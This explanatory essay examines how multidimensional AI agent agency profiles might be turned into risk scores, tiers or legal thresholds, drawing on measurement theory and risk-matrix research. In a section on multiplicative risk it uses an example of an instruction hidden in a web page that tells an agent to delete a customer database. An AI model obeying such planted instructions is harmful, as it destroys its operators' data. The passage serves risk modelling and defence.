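# Turning Multidimensional AI Agency Profiles into a Risk Score or Legal Threshold

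## What an agency profile is and why people want one number

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or operating equipment, with limited human direction. Agents vary widely in how much they do alone, how much of the world they can change and how many kinds of work they can handle. Each way in which one system can be more agentic than another is called a dimension. An assessor assigns a system a level on each dimension, usually a whole number on a short scale, and the system's agency profile lists these levels separately. The levels are ordinal, so a 4 for autonomy means more autonomy than a 3, but not by any fixed amount.

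A profile describes a system, but people who run, insure or regulate agents have to make decisions, and most of those decisions call for a single result. That result can be a composite score, which is one number calculated from several dimensions, or a risk tier, which is one of a few ordered classes that each carry their own controls or duties. Laws more often need a yes or a no, so they use a threshold, and a duty applies only to systems at or above it. An aggregation rule is the formula or procedure that turns a profile into any of these results.

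### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

Nobody has settled which dimensions belong in a profile. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers evaluate agents and organises the field under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. It also finds that the term "agent" still has no standard definition.

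*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science and draws four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Other researchers have since used these dimensions. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them to define an agent before assessing whether existing tests suit government work.

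Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted its levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a goal into parts, order them and trade them off against each other. Generality is the breadth of tasks and contexts in which the agent works well. In the table, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, normally a person or group.

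| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
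| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does every task in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Many subgoals that need balancing and sequencing | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Generates its own goals without bound | Every human cognitive task |

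Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Its level comes from a small matrix rather than a ladder of descriptions. The matrix crosses the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. Levels run from zero, for observation only, to five, for comprehensive control of a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give critical infrastructure controllers as an example of level five.

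They consider the dimensions together, arguing that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both limited and robustly aligned with what people want. The significance of a 5 for autonomy therefore depends on the agent's ratings on other dimensions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scheme to four real systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
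|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo vehicle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games, and its moves affect nothing outside them. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, affects the world only through what readers do with its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a language model, has the same level of generality as ChatGPT-3.5, but its tools let it operate a browser and send commands to other software, which puts it a level higher on efficacy. It can also coordinate longer sequences of action. The Waymo car only drives, but it drives itself among pedestrians and other traffic, where many of its actions are hard to reverse.

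These profiles are now historical. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists October 28, 2025 as the retirement date of both Claude Sonnet 3.5 models. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and AlphaGo from the 2010s. Waymo's profile is also dated, but its service is still running and growing. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put it at 14 cities.

### Four example agents

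Invented agents make it easier to compare aggregation rules on the same numbers. The grid controller operates power switches under close supervision, with an engineer ready to take over at any moment. The research assistant searches the literature and drafts reports, which people read and act on. The coding agent plans, writes and tests changes to a company's software, and asks for human help only when something falls outside its agreed conditions. The game player acts alone inside a simulation of one game.

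| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Research assistant | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Game player | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The levels alone give little basis for deciding which of these agents deserves more concern. The coding agent scores at least as high as the research assistant on every dimension, so any rule that treats higher levels as more risk will rate it at least as risky. In each of the other five pairs, each agent scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Someone has to decide whether the grid controller's 5 for efficacy outweighs the game player's 5 for autonomy, because the profiles don't include a way to weigh one dimension against another.

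Real agents' scores also differ between dimensions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model rate 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents built on its models) from 1 to 10, separately for risk and autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These differences are large, although some of the actions may have been simulated and the ratings are a model's judgement.

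### Why the thing scored is a deployment

An agency profile describes a model together with its tools, permissions and environment. The research assistant and the coding agent could run on the same model and still have different profiles, because one has a library search and a text editor while the other has permission to change a company's software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make this point about efficacy, noting that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with the environment and the tools around it.

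Permissions matter as much as tools. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework at the oil company ExxonMobil that uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It has level 4 capability, which means it can do open-ended work toward a goal without supervision of each step. The company runs it at level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. Level 2, where the system only recommends repairs, would also be viable, so the same system has at least two defensible autonomy levels. Zheng and colleagues add that its sub-agents each rate only level 3 for capability, and the system reaches level 4 when a supervising agent chains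 them together. Scoring the sub-agents separately would therefore have understated the system's capability.

Users also affect how autonomously an agent operates. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. For this reason, Anthropic describes autonomy as an emergent characteristic of a deployment. A single indicator such as this share can easily mislead, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in.

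People who work on financial risk have come to a similar view. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out five tiers of autonomy, each defined partly by who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue, and states that "The tier attaches to the deployment." On this account, a highly autonomous deployment with a tested way of shutting down safely may be less dangerous than a less autonomous one with an unreliable human backup. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insurance, likewise derives expected losses from an agent's observed behaviour, its deployment context and the customer's exposure.

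Scoring deployments is difficult because one model may be used in thousands of them, and its developer often cannot see how customers have set them up, as Anthropic admits of its own customers. A profile also becomes outdated when someone adds a tool, a memory or a permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing each deployment regularly, but concede that it is unclear when a modified agent has become a different one.

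### What a single result is for

A number that serves one purpose well can be useless for another, because the same mistake can have different consequences. The two possible mistakes are a missed danger, where a harmful system scores low, and a false alarm, where a harmless one scores high.

The least demanding use of a single score is deciding which systems to review first when a team has more agents than it can review. A false alarm takes up some hours of a reviewer's time and delays the review of another system. A missed danger leaves a harmful system near the bottom of the queue, where it may do damage before anyone looks at it, although a later review can still catch it. Only the order matters, so rough measurements suit this use. Anthropic says its own 1-to-10 ratings are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single rating in absolute terms.

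Sorting systems into tiers of controls also requires someone to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a working example for agents that organisations build for their own use. It rates them on twelve dimensions at three levels each. On autonomy, an agent that needs a human in the loop for every action is rated low, and one with no real-time oversight is rated high. A system placed in too low a tier keeps running with safeguards meant for a less dangerous one, and the people around it may relax because it has passed an assessment. If the tier is too high, staff keep approving actions that never needed approval. Anthropic argues that compulsory approval of every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but habitual approval is a real problem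 for any tier that relies on people to approve actions.

If a legal threshold misses a dangerous system, the firm has no duty under it, and the harm falls largely on outsiders who had no say in the deployment. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws this distinction in defending thresholds based on computing power and development cost. If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to register a system with the government, a mistaken trigger does little harm. If crossing it prevents the developer from deploying the system, the threshold needs careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to revise it.

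The comparison has a simple mathematical form, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out for the decision to deploy a model. Deployment is the better choice only while

P(unsafe) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(safe) × cost of a false alarm.

If an unsafe deployment is L times as bad as a needless delay, the condition is met only when the odds of the system being unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad should therefore accept odds of at most 1 to 100. Reaching those odds from even odds takes at least 915 trials without a failure if the harm in question has a rate of one in a hundred, and at least 92,097 if the rate is one in ten thousand.

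One score may therefore need several thresholds. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a duty to register, so L is large and the threshold should be low. A mistaken ban does more harm, so the threshold for a ban should be higher. The formula also requires a probability of harm, which an agency score is not, so L alone cannot determine the threshold until someone has established how often systems with a given score cause harm. Even then, part of the choice is a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists three trade-offs that whoever sets the threshold has to make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

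### The case for regulating by agency level

The clearest argument for wanting a number comes from *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), by Boddy and Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They treat agency as a property separate from intelligence and want regulators to measure and limit it directly. Without uniform metrics, they argue, policymakers have only broad categories, which are hard to apply and may be too strict or too lax.

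The proposal has four parts. Regulators would require pre-release tests, tied to standardised agency levels, to check that high-risk agents stay controllable and within their limits under adversarial conditions. Each industry or application would have its own agency limit, so a very capable system might have to run at low agency in a sensitive setting. Insurers would charge more for high-agency systems in such settings unless the firm added safety mechanisms, giving firms a financial reason to choose safer designs. Nobody could develop or deploy an agent that exceeded overall hard ceilings, which would be comparable to emission standards or limits on nuclear material.

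Insurers need a way to price the risk from agents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose many contributors include insurers and AI company staff, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that most insurers' exposure to agents comes through existing cyber and liability policies that were not priced to cover it. They call for a rating schedule for agentic systems, modeled on the one insurers use for fire protection. The schedule would use performance tests and safeguards as well as the system's specifications, so agency would be one factor in the price.

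Boddy and Joseph use different dimensions from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Theirs are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without human oversight) and goal persistence (how hard it pursues a goal despite obstacles). Only independent operation closely resembles one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, autonomy. None of the three corresponds to efficacy, so an agent could have identical readings in a video game and in a power station, and the limits for each domain would have to account for the difference.

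To measure the three dimensions, Boddy and Joseph proposed training probes, which are simple statistical tools for reading a model's internal activity. An "agency slider" for each dimension would then adjust that activity until the probe's reading reached a target between −1 and 1. They offered this as a hypothesis that still needed empirical validation. Even if the sliders work, they yield three readings, and the paper gives no rule for combining them into the agency level that a premium or a ceiling would refer to.

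Adding the readings together may not work. In Boddy and Joseph's example, an agent in critical infrastructure should have low independence and low rigidity but high goal persistence, because persistence makes it reliable. In a plain sum, that persistence would raise the agent's risk score. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each dimension, but would then have to decide whether exceeding one limit is enough to prohibit an agent that is well below the other two.

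## What arithmetic ordinal levels allow

The simplest way to turn a profile into a composite score is to average its levels. An average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a step in autonomy as equal to a step in efficacy. Ordinal levels give only an order, so they justify neither assumption.

People often agree on how to rank harms by severity without agreeing on how far apart they are. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harm from AI, therefore uses only the order of severities. In its example, annotators may reliably rank a financial loss above a minor inconvenience and below bodily harm, but would probably disagree about whether the two gaps are the same size.

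### Four kinds of scale

The standard account of what numbers can support comes from psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four types by how far someone can change the numbers without losing information. The scale type in each row of the table allows the statistics in that row and in the rows above it.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose no information | Example | Statistics allowed |
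|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Which thing has more | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | How large the differences are | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
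| Ratio | How many times larger one thing is | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

A statistic passes Stevens's test if it holds up under every change in the third column, and measurement theorists call a conclusion that passes the test meaningful. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a sound conclusion about length cannot depend on the choice between them. The claim that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C fails the test, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

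Ordinal levels can be recoded by replacing their numbers with any others in the same order, which leaves the information in a profile unchanged. If recoding changes which agent ranks highest, the ranking depended on the choice of numbers.

### Recoding the example agents

The table shows the four example agents' means under three codings. The first uses the levels as they stand. The second replaces 5 with 12 and keeps the other levels. The third replaces levels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this third coding among the usual options for numbering five ranks.

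| Agent | Levels as they stand | 5 becomes 12 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Research assistant | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Game player | 2.5 | 4.25 | 5.5 |
| Grid controller | 2.25 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Recoding 5 as 12 moves the game player and the grid controller above the coding agent. Nobody would choose 12 in practice, but the doubling scale is an ordinary choice, and it moves the research assistant from second place to last.

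Publishing a ranking also commits the publisher to claims about the relative sizes of the steps between levels. If levels 1 to 4 keep their numbers, the coding agent has the highest mean only if level 5 counts for less than 9. Ranking it first therefore implies that the step from 4 to 5 is less than five times the step from 3 to 4. Ranking the research assistant above the game player implies that the top step is less than twice the one below it. On the autonomy scale, human oversight disappears at the top step, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's descriptions don't establish how large that step is relative to the others.

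Multiplying the levels does not solve the problem. The products are 144 for the coding agent, 54 for the research assistant, 15 for the game player and 10 for the grid controller. Recoding 5 as 12 leaves the coding agent in front, but recoding it as 80 puts the game player (240) and the grid controller (160) ahead of it. Ranking by product is the same as ranking by the sum of the levels' logarithms, and taking logarithms of positive numbers is itself a permitted recoding because it keeps their order. Logarithms shrink large numbers, so reversing the ranking takes a larger value than it does with addition.

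Organisations multiply ranks anyway. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product, rank severity from 1 to 10 and multiply that rank by others to get a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that ordinal scales do not define multiplication, and that nobody would try to multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact" without numbers attached. One AI provider scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the provider 0% for defining its method precisely, because its framework does not explain where the component scores come from.

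### Conclusions that survive

The coding agent scores higher than the research assistant in all three codings. No recoding can reverse their order, because the coding agent's level is at least as high on every dimension.

The game player also stays ahead of the grid controller as long as all four dimensions are recoded the same way. Sorted from high to low, the game player's levels are 5, 3, 1, 1 and the grid controller's are 5, 2, 1, 1, so any such recoding gives the game player the higher mean. But the scales don't require the same recoding for every dimension. If level 5 becomes 12 for efficacy only, the grid controller's mean rises to 4.0 and the game player's stays at 2.5.

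Taking an agent's highest level as its score has the same limitation. The scores are 5 for the grid controller and the game player, 4 for the coding agent and 3 for the research assistant, and a common recoding cannot change their order. But the order depends on treating a 5 for autonomy as equal to a 5 for efficacy. If an assessor decides that the autonomy numbers are too high and halves them, the game player's highest level becomes its 3 for goal complexity, and it drops from joint first to a tie with the research assistant.

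Stevens's table allows medians for ordinal data, but a median is a poor choice here because it also compares levels across dimensions and because it ignores extremes. If the score is the lower of the two middle levels, the grid controller and the game player both get 1, and the grid controller's control of power switches does not affect its score.

A gate is a condition on one dimension, or on a named combination of dimensions, that settles an agent's classification by itself, without comparing one dimension with another. Suppose an organisation reviews every agent with level 5 for autonomy or at least level 4 for efficacy. The game player and the grid controller both qualify. They would still qualify if someone renumbered each scale separately, because the gate refers to a described level, such as acting without any oversight, and the number is only a label for it. Gates do not rank the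 agents that meet them, and someone still has to decide where to set each one.

### Sums hidden inside a level

Even a single level can contain arithmetic on ranks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read an agent's efficacy level from this matrix:

| Degree of control | Simulated environment | Environment mediated by people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
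| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Every level below the top row of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table fits a sum, though they do not describe it as one. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive control count as 1, 2 and 3, and the environments, from left to right, add 0, 1 and 2. An agent with comprehensive control of a simulation therefore has the same level, 3, as one with constrained control of the physical world. Yet they describe simulations as often resettable and physical changes as potentially irreversible. If the physical environment added 4 instead of 2, constrained physical control would score 5 and comprehensive control of a simulation would still score 3.

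Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these levels as heuristics for use before deployment. They add that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses, and that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve the matrix. These reservations are sensible, but readers can easily overlook them when a profile lists an efficacy of 3 beside three other numbers.

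AIVSS, a system from the software security foundation OWASP, scores vulnerabilities in AI agents from 0 to 10. OWASP tells users not to average scores across findings, because an increase from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same difference in real harm or financial loss as an increase from 9.0 to 10.0. It advises them to prioritize by severity band instead, so findings scored 9.4 and 9.7 are both critical and have equal priority.

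This is good advice, but OWASP does not apply it to its own inputs. Part of each AIVSS score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, that an assessor rates as none (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). An agent rated partial on all ten gets 5, and an agent rated full on six and none on four gets 6. If "partial" counted for 0.7, the first agent would get 7 and rank above the second. Severity bands cannot correct this, because the sum helps determine which band a finding falls into.

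### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

Organisations have long relied on ranks in risk matrices, where the numbers given to the ranks can change which harm takes priority. A risk matrix is a grid that combines ratings of a harm's likelihood and severity and assigns a priority to each cell. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) examines a US Army matrix that numbers likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, then scores each cell by adding the two numbers with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall found no reason given for the numbers or the weights. A "likely" catastrophe scores 3.6, just below the 3.8 for an "almost certain" harm that is serious but not catastrophic. Numbering catastrophe 5 instead of 4 would raise the first score to 4.2 and reverse the order.

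Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found the more serious fault that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. When frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare, its ratings can be worse than random ones. In one of Cox's examples, retold by Krisper, a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, and a leak of ten pounds once a week loses 10. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the one-ounce leak would count as negligible in severity. The matrix would then rate the larger weekly loss as medium and the smaller one as high.

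The result about chance comes from a simple case, which Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out. Risk is frequency × severity, and the two inputs trade off exactly:

frequency = z − severity.

Suppose each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, its risk is their product, and a two-by-two matrix treats values above 0.5 as high and values below 0.5 as low. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 has a risk of 0.065, and the matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 and a frequency of 0.40 has a larger risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because both values are low. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix puts all such pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than a coin toss that would get half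 of them right on average.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the concern on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still put the real infections in the right order across its low and medium categories, although the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented hazards that followed the trend in the data. They concluded that users should not abandon risk matrices, but should use them to inform decisions rather than determine them.

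Autonomy and efficacy could easily be negatively correlated in agency profiles too, because people tend to supervise a system most closely where its mistakes would be worst. Among the example agents, the grid controller has the highest efficacy and the lowest autonomy, and the game player has the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four real systems do not fit this pattern, since the Waymo car has the highest level of both. Cox's argument also depends on risk being frequency times severity, and autonomy is not a frequency. The argument is a reason to check for negative correlation before trusting a grid of autonomy and efficacy, but it does not prove that such a grid would fail.

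Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains another of Cox's results that bears on yes-or-no rules. If every hazard in the top category must be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one, no top cell can share an edge with a bottom cell. Lines of equal risk slope downwards across the grid, while cell edges run vertically or horizontally, so near a shared edge some hazards in the bottom cell would be riskier than some in the top cell. The matrix therefore needs a third category to separate the two. A law that turns two coarse ratings into a yes or no has no third category, so if risk works as Cox assumes, the law can exempt some systems that are riskier than some it covers.

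### The case for averaging anyway

Researchers routinely average ordinal scales, such as five-point survey answers, and the practice has defenders. Stevens accepted that most scales psychologists used were ordinal, and that averaging them often led to "fruitful results". He thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose, and warned only that the means are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

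*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), the best-known attack on Stevens's rules, is a humorous story about a professor who sells shirt numbers from a machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the team's 1,600 numbers average 50.3, against 54.3 for the machine's whole stock, and calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added, yet the calculation gives good evidence that someone tampered with the machine.

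Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine. The numbers only label the players, but their mean also measures how biased the machine is, and they argue that this bias has an interval scale. On this reading, the statistician followed Stevens's rule. To defend averaging agency levels in the same way, someone would have to show that the average measures something definite that can be checked. Lord's professor could check the machine's bias by drawing more samples, but an average of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality does not yet measure anything that can be checked in that way.

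Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that a scale's type depends on the question as well as the data. They give the example of a reception where guests received consecutive raffle tickets and number 126 won. Someone checking a ticket would treat 126 as a label, while someone wondering how many people had come would treat it as a count. They also cite the statistician John Tukey, who thought it dangerous to let scale types limit the choice of statistics, because all knowledge rests on some approximation. They recommend analysing the data first and then asking whether the data could plausibly have the kind of scale the conclusion requires.

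Defenders of ordinary averaging find their strongest evidence in simulations published by Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich in 1966, in which the difference between ordinal and interval scales hardly mattered for typical data. Velleman and Wilkinson call arguments of this kind somewhat ad hoc. The results also depend on having many observations. Surveys have many and usually compare groups of people, often with several questions about one attitude, so uneven steps between levels may have little effect on the comparison. An agency profile has only four numbers, each describing something different, and one uneven step can decide where an agent ranks.

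Velleman and Wilkinson's advice is still useful for profiles. The coding agent ranks first only if the top step is less than five times the one below it, which many assessors might accept. The research assistant ranks above the game player only if the top step is less than double the one below it, which is much harder to defend. A team that only needs to order its review queue could reasonably use the average and treat the middle places as a tie. A regulator that attaches a duty to an average of 2.6 would be relying on the assumption that is harder to defend, since that threshold separates the research assistant from the game player.

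### What would justify stronger arithmetic

In 1964, Tukey and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the theory of conjoint measurement, which derives interval scales from rankings of combinations. Assessors only have to say which of two combinations, such as "autonomy 2 with efficacy 5" and "autonomy 4 with efficacy 3", concerns them more, not how much worse one level is than another. If their rankings meet certain conditions, each level can be given a number so that the sums for the combinations reproduce the rankings. These numbers measure both dimensions in a common unit.

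One condition is independence. If assessors are more worried by autonomy 4 than by autonomy 3 at one level of efficacy, they have to be more worried by it at every level. Another condition, double cancellation, makes the trade-offs consistent. Suppose assessors are at least as worried by

- autonomy 2 with efficacy 4 as by autonomy 3 with efficacy 3, and
- autonomy 3 with efficacy 5 as by autonomy 4 with efficacy 4.

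Then the assessors must be at least as worried by the grid controller's levels (autonomy 2, efficacy 5) as by the coding agent's (autonomy 4, efficacy 3). If they are more worried by the coding agent's, no set of numbers for the levels can make a sum of autonomy and efficacy match their judgements.

Some plausible judgements would fail the test. Goal persistence, which Boddy and Joseph want high in critical infrastructure, could make an agent harder to stop elsewhere. If its effect on concern changes direction with the setting, independence fails and no sum will work across settings. Also, with only six levels per dimension, rankings usually narrow the numbers to a range without fixing them exactly. Even a perfect result would measure the assessors' concern, which may not match the harm agents do.

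The other way to justify stronger arithmetic is to tie levels to a measurable quantity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does this with likelihood levels that each cover a tenfold range. Level 5 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and level 8 from 1 in 10 to certainty. Because the definition fixes this spacing, a level can't be arbitrarily renumbered as, say, 12. Moving up two levels means a hundredfold increase in likelihood, and adding levels corresponds to multiplying probabilities, apart from the rounding within each level. Two events on the same level may differ in likelihood by a factor of almost ten.

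Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measures for two of their dimensions. For goal complexity, they propose the length of the tasks that an agent can reliably complete, measured by how long the same work takes people. Time has a ratio scale, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one, but it is not necessarily twice as complex, because a long task can be repetitive and a short one can involve several conflicting aims. For the degree of control within efficacy, they mention empowerment, which measures from 0 to 1 how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They set the boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive control at 0.33 and 0.67. Empowerment leaves out how much the environment matters to people, so it could replace the rows of the efficacy matrix but not the columns.

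Measured quantities still need a common unit before anyone adds them. Suppose one agent handles 8-hour tasks and has an empowerment of 0.2, and another handles 7.9-hour tasks and has an empowerment of 0.9. Adding the two figures puts the second agent ahead, 8.8 to 8.2, but with time in minutes, the first agent leads, 480.2 to 474.9. Multiplying puts the second agent ahead in either unit, because switching from hours to minutes multiplies both scores by 60.

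## Adding or multiplying autonomy, capability and access

Better measurement would not settle whether to add the dimensions or multiply them. The choice depends on how harm occurs, especially whether a low level on one dimension would prevent it. Most published formulas for agents combine autonomy with some measure of capability (what the agent can do) or access (the data, tools and permissions available to it). Access largely determines what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy.

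The AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford (AIGI, 2025) recommends that risk managers model how harm arises wherever they can, because a harmful capability alone does not establish how much risk a system poses. Such a model also shows whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* similarly borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace to trace the pathways from a system to potential harm. A formula that adds or multiplies ratings is a very simple model of those pathways.

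### When harm needs every factor

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a web page, telling any agent that reads it to delete the customer database. The coding agent deletes the database only if it follows the instruction, is able to carry it out, has permission to do so, and nobody stops it in time. The probability of losing the database is then a product:

P(loss) = P(follows) × P(able) × P(permitted) × P(not stopped)

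Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the agent deletes the database in 8 out of 1,000 attempts on average. Without permission, the probability of deletion is zero, however capable or autonomous the agent is. Halving any of the four probabilities halves their product. Multiplying that product by severity gives the expected loss, which is $4,000 per attempt if losing the database costs $500,000.

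*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a web guide to scoring AI systems, lists as a drawback of multiplication its assumption of independence, which may not hold. The formula above does not need independence, because each step is conditional on the ones before it. The problem arises when an assessor rates each factor separately and then multiplies the ratings. A reviewer might stop 80% of harmful actions in general but only 60% of those by a very capable agent, whose explanations are more convincing. Using the general figure for that agent would halve its estimated risk, because it would put the share of harmful actions that get past the reviewer at 20% instead of 40%.

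A product of levels works like a product of probabilities only if a level of 0 means that harm cannot happen. Efficacy nearly meets this condition, since an agent at level 0 can only observe. Autonomy does not meet it, because an agent at level 0 does exactly what its principal dictates, and the principal may be malicious. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned if it obediently helps someone do harm. An agent with no goal can also do damage if it operates power switches and has a fault, even though the product of its levels would be zero.

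### Ratios depend on where the scale starts

A sum of levels rises by the same amount with each step, but a product doubles whenever one of its levels doubles. Moving from level 1 to level 2 therefore has the same proportional effect on a product as moving from level 2 to level 4.

These ratios have no fixed meaning unless the scale has a natural zero. Renumbering levels 0 to 5 as 1 to 6 changes how many times riskier one agent appears than another, even though the agents are the same.

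| Agent | Product, levels 0 to 5 | Multiple of grid controller | Product, levels 1 to 6 | Multiple of grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 144 | 14.4 | 400 | 5.6 |
| Research assistant | 54 | 5.4 | 192 | 2.7 |
| Game player | 15 | 1.5 | 96 | 1.3 |
| Grid controller | 10 | 1 | 72 | 1 |

An insurer that set premiums in proportion to the product would charge the coding agent's owner either 14.4 or 5.6 times as much as the grid controller's owner, depending on how the levels were numbered. Addition does not have this particular problem. The coding agent's levels add up to 14 and the grid controller's to 9, and after renumbering the sums are 18 and 13, still five apart.

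### Separate losses and independent routes

Addition works for harms that contribute separately to a total. If the coding agent's expected losses are $30,000 a year from leaked data and $20,000 a year from broken billing software, the total is $50,000. This holds even if the two tend to happen together, because expected losses always add. But dimensions such as autonomy and access rarely contribute separately, since an agent that can't affect anything does no damage when it acts on its own.

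*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* describes a measure of software security by Manadhata and Wing that uses addition in this way. The measure lists the entry points, communication channels and data through which someone could attack a program. It divides each one's rating for potential damage by the effort an attacker would need, then adds the results across classes of entry point.

When several routes lead to the same harm, adding their probabilities counts some cases twice and can give a total above 1. If the routes are independent, the correct formula works out the chance that none of them leads to harm and subtracts it from 1:

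P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

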